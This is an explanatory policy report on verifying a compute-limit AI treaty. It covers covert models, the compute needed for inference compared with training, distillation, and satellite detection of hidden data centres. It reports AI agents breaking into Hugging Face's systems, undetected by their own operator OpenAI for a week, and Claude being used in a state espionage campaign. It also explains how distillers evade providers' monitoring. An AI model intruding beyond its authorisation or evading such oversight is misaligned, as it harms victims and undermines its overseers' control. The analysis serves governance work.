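Five months later, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. Three days before the announcement, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) had referred to the discoveries in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. Both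 statements say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public or to the cryptography concerned, so they do not show that either company could read anyone's messages.

In this case, the government learned of the weaknesses because the companies reported them, and the public learned because the government and the companies disclosed them. Nobody had inferred the discoveries from the chips that the models ran on or from anything that happened to a victim. A state with a covert model would not have announced its discoveries. Even in this case, Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the companies were the only ones who knew.

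A cheater might also benefit from messages it recorded years ago. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). A state that found a usable weakness in the encryption could use it to read such an archive without accessing its rival's networks, so the rival would have nothing to detect.

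Encouragingly, two companies found weaknesses independently. If a covert model can find a flaw, someone else may find it too, and everyone can then change their encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA responded by urging operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027.

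This protection has limits. Anthropic and OpenAI had models of similar strength, but a covert model trained beyond the treaty's limit might have no equal, and researchers with permitted models might take years to find the same flaw. New codes also can't protect messages that the cheater has already recorded. A rival that did fix the flaw would end the advantage it gave the cheater without learning that a covert model existed, and the cheater could look for another flaw.

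### Two break-ins that were noticed

Unlike codebreaking, hacking requires entering someone else's computers, which gives the victim a chance to notice. Two recent cases of hacking done mostly by AI were discovered fairly quickly, for quite different reasons.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also sorted stolen data by intelligence value, a kind of analysis that leaves hardly any trace when it is not combined with hacking.

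Anthropic noticed because the group was using Anthropic's service. The operators pretended to be testing their clients' security, which worked for a while, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, the group was sending several requests a second, more than any person could. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating, closed the accounts, and informed victims and the authorities.

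A state running a covert model on its own chips has no outside provider to watch its requests, notice the pace or close its account. Lohn points out that AI companies can monitor attackers who need their servers, but that this becomes much harder once attackers can get capable AI elsewhere. If the attackers in this campaign had used a covert model, only the 30 organisations would have been in a position to notice, and the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard tools that many other hackers use. Some victims might still have caught them, but Anthropic's evidence that one AI model was behind the whole campaign came from its own records.

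The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is better evidence of what a victim can do alone. In July 2026, AI agents entered part of the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the break-in through its own monitoring, which uses AI to pick out suspicious events. Hugging Face then used another AI model, on its own computers, to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days.

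The agents' activity was conspicuous. Fortune (2026) reported in July that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. The agents were also not part of a planned intelligence operation, so a victim would probably find it harder to notice a state that was trying hard to hide.

When Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible, which model had driven the attack, or whether the attacker had misused a commercial service or run a freely available model. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents behind the attack were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face would have faced the same uncertainty if the attack had come from a covert model, and that model's owner would have had strong reasons not to come forward.

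OpenAI's own monitoring did not do well either. OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later, Fortune (2026) reported in August, although the agents were running under its control. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents had used a "substantial amount of inference compute". If a model's operator can miss a break-in on this scale, an inspector with only partial access to a declared data centre could easily miss one too.

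A self-hosted covert model would therefore probably have escaped Anthropic's kind of detection. It might well have triggered Hugging Face's alarm, but Hugging Face could not have identified the model. This difference is crucial for a treaty because a victim who notices an intrusion can fix the vulnerability and change its passwords, but can't accuse a particular state of illegal training based on an unexplained attack. Lohn adds that attackers could use AI to imitate another group's style, which would make false accusations more likely.

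The risk of detection also grows with the number of targets. If each target has a 5 per cent chance of noticing, a state that attacks 30 of them has a 79 per cent chance that at least one will. With three targets, the chance falls to 14 per cent. A state that used its covert model only against a few valuable targets might go undetected for years, but it would give up most of what the model could do, much as the Allies gave up some attacks to keep Bletchley Park's codebreaking secret.

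Some advantages would fade in the meantime. Lohn argues that superiority in hacking is usually brief, because defenders repair weaknesses and competitors catch up. A covert model could keep finding new weaknesses, but each break-in would give someone another chance to notice. Even if AI disguised the attack, investigators could still examine the attacker's motives, who owned the computers it used and the communications of the people in charge. Some governments also break into rivals' networks to watch for preparations for an attack. A spy agency that did this might find the covert model, as Cairncross found the secret of Enigma, instead of inferring its existence from the damage.

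## How much computing does it take to use a model, compared with training it?

Chips that can train a powerful model in a few months can also run tens or hundreds of thousands of copies of it. A cheater would need more chips only for the largest uses, such as automating much of an economy. Two standard approximations show why.

### Counting the operations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every weight in use multiplies one number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight:

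Operations to generate a token ≈ 2 × active parameters

A model's parameters are its weights, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. In many recent models, only a small share of the parameters are active at a time. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with public weights, has a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

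Training starts with the same two operations per weight, as the model processes a token and makes its prediction. The training program then works backwards from the error. For each weight it calculates how the error would change if the number coming into the weight changed, which it needs for the previous layer of the model. It also calculates how the error would change if the weight itself changed, which tells it how to adjust the weight. Each calculation takes another multiplication and another addition, so the total is six operations per weight for every token of training data:

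Operations to train a model ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Both formulas leave out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the text before it. Attention adds little computing for short texts but a lot for long ones.

Dividing one formula by the other cancels out the size of the model. By the time a model has generated three tokens for every token in its training data, running it has taken as many operations as training it did.

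### A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose a state has a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e, ten times the size of the building in the opening example, and trains a model on it for 90 days. With the same assumptions as before, 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40 per cent of that peak in practice, the total is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 days ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

This is about 30 times the limit in the example treaty. Suppose also that the finished model has 200 billion active parameters, so that each token takes 4 × 10^11 operations, and that the cluster gets only 10 per cent of its peak speed when it runs the model:

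100,000 × 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ (4 × 10^11) = 25 million tokens a second

An agent is a copy of the model that works through a task by itself. If each agent generates 50 tokens a second, the cluster can run 500,000 of them at once, or five per chip, without new hardware. At this rate, running the model would take 360 days to use as many operations as training it did.

The assumptions about the model and the chips' speed are in line with outside estimates for commercial models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, and that companies got roughly 5 to 30 per cent of their chips' peak speed during inference.

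Inference uses less of the chips' computing capacity than training does. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips must read its weights from memory at every step, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many requests together, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every request.

A deployment also has a minimum size, because it needs enough memory to hold the model's weights. If a model has five trillion total parameters and stores each in half a byte, its weights take up 2.5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so four ordinary AI servers, with 32 H100s between them, would be enough to start using the model.

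Epoch AI's October estimate of how much work 500,000 agents could do drew on tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. An agent running around the clock at 50 tokens a second generates 4.3 million tokens a day. On tasks the model can do at all, the cluster would therefore do the daily work of roughly 270,000 to 2.7 million people.

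Varying one assumption at a time changes the number of agents considerably, but never enough to make the model useless.

| Change to the example | Agents the cluster can run |
|---|---|
| None | 500,000 |
| 5 per cent of peak speed instead of 10 | 250,000 |
| 30 per cent of peak speed | 1.5 million |
| 50 billion active parameters instead of 200 billion | 2 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 100,000 |
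| 10,000 chips instead of 100,000 | 50,000 |

### What long tasks consume

The largest error in the example probably comes from counting only the tokens that agents write, because agents read far more than they write. Before each new step, an agent usually sends its instructions, files and earlier results back through the model.

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens used over a year through its service, which gives developers access to models from dozens of companies. In October 2026, the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Conversations with agents averaged 112 turns, and 99 per cent of the tokens that agents used were input. If each turn is one request of average size, a conversation uses nearly 10 million tokens, of which the model generates fewer than 100,000.

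Chips generate output more slowly when the input is long. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimated how fast 3.4 million of Nvidia's recent chips could run Kimi K2.6, using measurements from real systems to correct its calculations. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. That fell to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and 500 million with 128,000.

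A rough way to scale these results to the hidden cluster is to count each of those chips as 2.5 H100e and assume that speed falls in proportion to active parameters. The cluster could then run about 750,000 agents on short inputs, 230,000 on medium ones and 19,000 on long ones. The average agent request on OpenRouter falls between the medium and long ones.

But the lowest figure is probably an underestimate. Epoch AI treats every request as new, whereas an agent mostly rereads text that the model has just processed. Operators can keep the results of that processing in memory, and OpenRouter's customers pay nearly eight times as much for new input as for input stored this way. The cluster could therefore probably run a number of agents in the high tens of thousands or low hundreds of thousands. At METR's rates, even 19,000 agents would do the work of 10,000 to 100,000 people.

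### When a cheater would need more chips

The 500,000-agent version of the example gives a rate of 250 tokens a second per chip. The table uses that rate, so long inputs would raise all its chip counts.

| Use | Tokens a second | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|
| A research staff of 1,000 agents | 50,000 | 200 |
| A workforce of 500,000 agents | 25 million | 100,000 |
| The work of 10 million office workers | 93 million to 930 million | 370,000 to 3.7 million |
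| Heavy use by software engineers worldwide | 200 million to 4 billion | 800,000 to 16 million |
| The work of 100 million office workers | 930 million to 9.3 billion | 3.7 million to 37 million |

The row on software engineers uses Epoch AI's estimate of demand if all engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The rows on office workers use METR's token counts, which come from software tasks and may not fit other kinds of work.

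A cheater would outgrow the hidden cluster between the second and third rows of the table. Doing the work of 10 million people would take roughly four to 37 times as many chips as that cluster has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total computing at about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts, so the upper end of that range is more than twice what OpenAI had. The work of 100 million people could require more chips than the estimated world stock of 15 million H100e. A state could not add computing on this scale in secret, though it might divert chips it had already declared for permitted work.

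Serving the public takes much less computing per person than replacing workers does. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and Epoch AI reports that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference. With the same computing per user, the hidden cluster could serve more than 100 million people, but most of them would ask only a few questions a day. A state that kept its model secret would have no public users and could give all the chips to a few thousand officials and scientists.

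As the industry grows, a buildout also has to be larger to stand out. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the new computing capacity that manufacturers sell is doubling every nine months. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, which equals the capacity of the hidden cluster every four or five days.

Chips are also improving at inference faster than they are gaining raw speed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that capped chips by H100 equivalents would therefore let the number of agents per unit of permitted computing keep rising, even if the models became no more efficient.

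### Buying capability with more thinking

An operator can improve a trained model's answers by using more computing on each question, which the example so far has left out. The model can write out longer reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. This is called inference scaling, and it became prominent in 2024 when OpenAI released o1, a model whose scores on a hard mathematics test rose as it was given more time to reason.

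In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) worked out what greater use of inference would mean for rules based on training. He cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference on a task often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much training. As a rule of thumb, he treats a tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

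The rule implies that a state could obey the example treaty's limit of 10^25 operations and still match the illegal model, which took 3 × 10^26, by letting its legal model use 135 times as much computing on each task. There would be no forbidden training run to detect. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times as much computing for inference.

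The training limit would still have some effect, because the legal model would need more computing to do the same work. If it used as much computing per token as the illegal one, matching the work of 500,000 agents would take 13.5 million H100e instead of 100,000. The gap would be smaller in practice, since a model with less training usually also has fewer parameters. But a state that wanted both high ability and a large workforce would still save a lot of computing by breaking the training limit, and it would have much less computing to hide afterwards.

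Ord also concludes that a new model could affect the world less suddenly if it needs more inference to perform well. Ord quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips that trained a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. If the model needs 100 times as much inference, the developer can give it only 1 per cent as many tasks on the first day. In the example, the cluster would do the work of 5,000 agents instead of 500,000. If the cheater's plans depended on doing many tasks at once, it would have to build more data centres first, which would give other states more time to react.

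They would gain little time if the cheater had only a few important questions. Ord points out that an operator can choose how much inference to use on each task, perhaps 100,000 times the normal amount for the most important ones. If a task normally takes a million tokens, that is 100 billion, which the cluster can generate in a little over an hour. The state could run about 20 such tasks a day on the cluster, and two a day even in the 10,000-chip building.

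How much a state would gain from using more computing to run a model depends on the problem. Ord expects this approach, called inference scaling, to help most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, or where people would need a long time to find them. Codebreaking fits this description well, but judging what a foreign leader intends does not. Many methods also reach a point beyond which more computing brings no improvement. Developers have been raising that limit, and OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model.

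Ord considers changing the legal threshold to count inference as well as training, but sees a serious problem. Existing thresholds separate models that could be dangerous from those that could not. A threshold that included inference would depend on how each operator used a model, so monitors would have to keep checking that use for as long as anyone had a copy. As a partial remedy, Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold for models trained to make good use of long thinking. This would catch some of the models that fall below the main threshold, but it would make the rule more complicated.

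### Running one model in many places

Ord also notes that operators can spread inference over many locations much more easily than training. Chips training a model have to keep exchanging adjustments to its weights, so developers benefit greatly from putting them in one data centre, whereas two agents working on different tasks need not communicate.

After training, the state in the example could therefore split its 100,000 chips among 100 sites of 1,000 each. Each site would run 5,000 agents and draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the level below which satellite detection starts to become unreliable. The original cluster would draw about 100 megawatts, so monitors who had missed it for 90 days might still notice it in later images. Splitting it up would remove much of that chance just as the state began to use the model.

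Spreading the chips across several sites would create other risks. Trucks would have to move the chips, every site would hold a copy of the weights, and more technicians and guards would know that something was there. For a state with good control of its people, those risks may be better than leaving a large installation in one place.

### How AI companies divide their computing

Ord's analysis covers two possible futures. In one, companies use most of the extra inference to serve customers. In the other, they use most of it inside the laboratory, where a model that thinks for a long time produces training material for the next model. The second would make a covert model harder to detect in use, since the developer would do the long thinking before deployment and could end up with a model that needed less of it.

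Company accounts suggest that serving users does not yet take most of AI companies' computing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing evenly between research and inference in 2025, after research took the larger share in 2024. It estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing for inference. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serve customers.

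These categories do not cleanly separate training from inference, because AI companies also run models to do research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research and development took about 12 per cent of its research computing in one week of July. An inspector who saw a company running a model for its own staff could not assume that training had finished.

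The training formula also leaves out much of the computing needed to produce a model. Epoch AI finds that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to the final training runs. If a cheater had to do similar work, it would use well over 3 × 10^26 operations before it had a model worth running, and monitors would have more time to notice. It could avoid some of this work by copying published methods or stealing unpublished ones.

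## Can distillation and cheaper inference shrink what monitors could see?

If AI keeps getting more efficient at its recent pace, 500,000 agents that fill a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would need only about 10,000 chips two years later. A cheater could make the same reduction within a week by training a smaller model to imitate the covert one, but the smaller model would probably be worse at hard and unfamiliar problems.

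### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller or weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes how a teacher can help at several stages of training. A full version would go roughly like this:

1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skills it wants. The teacher can write many of them.
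2. The teacher answers the prompts, preferably writing out its reasoning too.
3. The developer removes duplicates and mistakes, often using the teacher to find them.
4. A training program adjusts the student's weights until the student predicts the teacher's text, token by token, as closely as it can.
5. The student tries new problems, the teacher grades the attempts, and the program reinforces whatever worked.

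A developer that has the teacher's weights can train the student on more than the teacher's text. Before choosing each token, the teacher gives every possible token a probability, and the student can learn to match all of these probabilities. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 95 per cent and "Sydney" 4 per cent as the capital of Australia, the student also learns that Sydney is the most likely wrong answer. A cheater could do this with its own covert model as the teacher, but someone who collects answers from a rival's service usually sees only the text.

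The large model has to run first, to produce the training data. In the example, the covert model has 200 billion active parameters and the cluster generates 25 million tokens a second. Suppose the cheater wants a student with 20 billion active parameters, which needs a tenth of the arithmetic per token, and trains it on 10 trillion tokens of the covert model's output. The cluster takes 4.6 days to generate them. Training the student then takes:

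6 × 20 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^24 operations

The cluster can do that in a little over eight hours. The run would use only about an eighth of the computing the example treaty allows, so an inspector who judged it by that amount would think it was legal. Monitors would have about five days to catch the large cluster running the covert model. After that, the cheater could move its agents to 10,000 chips and switch off or disperse the rest.

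But a student trained with so little computing would almost certainly be weaker than its teacher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that developers can cut inference computing tenfold, through distillation and by training small models for much longer, if they use 10 to 100 times as much computing for training. Training the covert model this way would take at least 3 × 10^27 operations, or two and a half years on the hidden cluster. A cheater that wanted a small model with no loss of ability would therefore give monitors far longer to detect the training.

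### What the student loses

A student model learns from a sample of its teacher's behaviour, so it should do worst on problems that the sample doesn't cover. The evidence for this is thin. CNAS reports that Chinese models come close to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but lag on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles whose rules the solver has to work out from a few examples. American companies say several of these Chinese models were distilled from theirs. This fits the idea that distillation transfers familiar skills better than general reasoning, but CNAS points out that developers with limited computing might also focus on software because it makes money. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

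Even if the loss is real, a cheater can work around much of it by keeping the full model for the hardest questions and using the student for the rest. Codebreaking and weapons design involve unfamiliar problems, but they may need only a few agents. Routine programming or translation needs many more, and a student can probably do most of it. At the rates in the example, 1,000 agents running the full model need 200 chips and 499,000 agents running the student need 9,980, which together is about a tenth of the original cluster.

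### Quantisation, mixture-of-experts models and speculative decoding

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run without training a student, for example by quantisation, which means storing each weight less precisely. Rounding a trillion 16-bit weights to four bits cuts the memory they take up from two terabytes to 500 gigabytes, so seven H100s can hold the model instead of 25. The model can also run faster, because the chips have less to read from memory at each step. The rounding introduces small errors, and if it is too coarse the answers get worse.

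A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.6, for instance, does about a thirtieth of the arithmetic it would do if it used all its parameters. The design saves no memory, since any expert may be needed for the next token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that among models with public weights, this design did best at moderate and high levels of spending, while ordinary models were cheaper for easier work. They caution that many of the mixture-of-experts models were also newer. Sending data between experts also makes the design less efficient at small scale, they add, so it would suit a cheater with many tiny sites less well.

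In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, keeping the draft up to the first token it rejects. The chips read the large model's weights from memory once for the whole group instead of once per token. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time and the large model accepts each with 80 per cent probability, each pass of the large model produces 3.4 tokens on average. The total arithmetic goes up slightly because the work on rejected tokens is wasted, and the small model also needs some memory. The gain is therefore much smaller on a busy cluster, where the operator already keeps the chips occupied by processing many requests together.

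The cheater could expect a saving far smaller than the more than 400-fold obtained by multiplying these figures, because the example already counts some of the savings. It assumes that only some of the model's parameters are active and that each weight takes up half a byte. Its figure for the chips' speed comes from estimates for commercial companies, which use many of the same methods.

### Falling prices and falling computing

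The price of AI is falling much faster than the amount of computing it requires. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

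The newer model did not necessarily use 13 times less computing for each year that passed, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of ability falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for being first. Competition also contributed to an earlier price drop that *Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes, from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to six cents in late 2024.

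Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate how much of the fall in prices came from better algorithms. They looked at models with public weights, which any company can offer, so competition keeps prices close to the cost of running them. They then divided out the falling price of chips. Overall prices for a given test score had fallen five- to tenfold a year, but better algorithms accounted for only about threefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the estimate as 3.22-fold, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

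If the computing required falls threefold a year, a tenfold reduction takes about two years and a hundredfold reduction about four. The confidence interval for that rate puts the tenfold reduction anywhere from 15 months to more than five years away. Applying the 13-fold annual fall in price to computing would wrongly shorten the estimate for a tenfold reduction to 11 months.

| Saving in computing | H100e for 500,000 agents | Approximate power | H100e for the work of 10 million office workers | Time at threefold a year |
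|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 370,000 to 3.7 million | – |
| Tenfold | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 37,000 to 370,000 | 2.1 years |
| Hundredfold | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 3,700 to 37,000 | 4.2 years |

The column on office workers should worry monitors most. Without any reduction in computing, the cheater would need more chips for that use, and getting them might expose it. If the work took a hundredth of the computing, the cheater could do it with the chips it already had and leave more than half of them idle. Customers and employees would still notice that a model was doing the work, but the computing might no longer expose the cheater.

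The cheater would probably run out of memory before reaching a hundredfold saving. A thousand H100s have 80 terabytes of memory in total, or 160 megabytes for each of 500,000 agents. That memory must hold the model's weights and a record of what every agent has read, which can take gigabytes per agent on a long task. To reach the full saving, the cheater would need to cut memory use almost as sharply as arithmetic.

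Waiting for efficiency to improve also makes a covert model less valuable. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability about threefold each year. They conclude that monitors will have to watch a growing share of the world's computing, because ever smaller clusters will be able to train dangerous models. The covert model in the example used 30 times the treaty's limit. At that rate of improvement, if the limit stayed the same, other states could legally train an equally good model after about three years, before the hundredfold saving arrived.

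### Would a cheater use fewer chips?

AI companies have mostly responded to lower costs by using more AI. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running the best models rose three- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports that the price of a completed task stopped falling even as tokens kept getting cheaper, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Cheap models could also make vast numbers of agents affordable, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an estimate that nearly two billion could soon exist if they all ran on such models.

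A cheating government would also be tempted to use efficiency gains to run more agents. If its 100,000 chips have escaped notice so far, a tenfold saving would let it run five million agents in the same building. The site would use as much power as before, and monitors would have the same chance of finding it. But a government has no customers to serve, and it may care more about secrecy than about a few million more agents. It could instead run the same number of agents on fewer chips, which commercial developers rarely have reason to do.

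### Distilling a rival's permitted models

A state could also avoid much of its own training by distilling models that the treaty allows other parties to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's later accusations brought the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, another American think tank. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million of these, made in little more than six weeks, to operators linked to Alibaba.

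American officials treat distillation as central to China's AI industry. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies and say that distillation has shortened their development times and reduced their costs. According to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, China rejects such accusations and Moonshot denies having built its Kimi K3 model this way.

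Training on the collected answers takes little computing. CNAS cites an estimate that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 400 billion tokens would take 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the example treaty's limit. The state would still need a reasonably good model to start from, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that distillation does not work well below some minimum amount of computing. But the state could train that starting model openly under the treaty.

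How much the distillers gained is less clear. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that in September an American developer tested the newest model from Zhipu (Z.AI). The model could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-year. But SCSP warns that a narrowing gap is not proof that distillation narrowed it, since Chinese engineers have also made real advances.

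Copying a permitted model would seldom put a state ahead of that model's owner. A cheater would gain more by catching up through distillation, which takes little computing, and then using its hidden computing to go further.

The Chinese military already looks for small models that it can run itself. For *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick examined thousands of the military's procurement documents. Units asked for systems built on DeepSeek's models to translate documents, coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles and practise cyberattacks. In May 2025 a military laboratory requested just 16 H100 chips for research that used a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba model with 32 billion. The DeepSeek model would fit on two of those chips at two bytes per weight. McFaul and Bresnick say only that DeepSeek's models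 were "reportedly distilled" from American ones. Researchers also can't tell from requests for equipment how widely the military uses it.

Reuters found more direct evidence when it reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, many by researchers with military links. One intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that the model could work entirely inside military networks. Researchers at a military university shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, where it could help choose targets even after the drone lost contact with its operators.

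### What the provider can see

Distilling a rival's model leaves records on the rival's computers, which monitors could also check. CNAS lists the clues: what the prompts ask for, who pays, where the connection comes from and how an account behaves over time. OpenAI looks for users who have its models score answers, reveal their reasoning or write large amounts of training data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*.

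The accounts in Anthropic's first report averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so most may have looked ordinary. Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts because they shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and it traced some of them to individual researchers. It caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting data, before the resulting model came out. A detection like this would warn a treaty's monitors during training, before they could learn anything from the model's use.

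A careful government would leave fewer clues. CNAS explains that a distiller can divide its requests among several providers, so that each sees only a fragment, and that cloud companies often promise not to share customers' data with the model's developer. Proxy services hide where requests come from. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Detection can also be slow. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning that had begun by the first week of July.

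The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to compare records with one another and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns less. A treaty could require providers to report suspected distillation campaigns to the monitors.

Even perfect reporting would cover only the period when the distiller was collecting answers. Once the distiller had enough answers, it could train and run the student on its own chips without contacting the provider again. It could also download a model with public weights and distil that in private. A state that distilled its own covert model would have no outside provider at any stage, so monitors would again have to look for the building that housed the chips.

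## How small a hidden computing site can monitors find?

Monitors can probably find a site of about 10,000 H100e in satellite images if its owner doesn't try to hide it. Sites not much smaller than that look like ordinary commercial buildings. A cheater needs far fewer chips for some uses, such as running 1,000 agents, which takes about 200.

### What a site looks like from outside

Almost all the electricity a computing site uses leaves as heat, so cooling equipment is usually the clearest sign of what is inside. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign becomes less clear as sites get smaller.

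| H100e | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A few outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest of these sites stands out because its cooling is unusual for a building of its size. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. The smallest site fits into a 12-metre container.

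Analysts also look for large flat-roofed halls, electrical substations and rows of backup generators, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A warehouse can be just as big, but it has mostly trucks and loading bays around its edges. Analysts can also follow construction by comparing images from different months. But FAS concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and warns that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no clear visual signs.

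Researchers can only roughly estimate the size of the sites they find. Epoch AI counts and measures a site's cooling fans, but its estimate may be off by a factor of two in either direction, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI also expects to miss some sites that are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumours or existing databases.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin, coming from one 2025 test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest it missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

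The number of chips at a 10-megawatt site also depends on their type. Koopmanschap and Barten count about one kilowatt for each H100. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, includes the electricity for cooling and gets about 1.6 kilowatts, so the site would hold only about 6,000 H100s. With Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled chips, the same 10 megawatts could support the equivalent of nearly 11,000 H100s. As chips become more efficient, a cheater can fit more computing under the same threshold.

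### How running a model differs from training one

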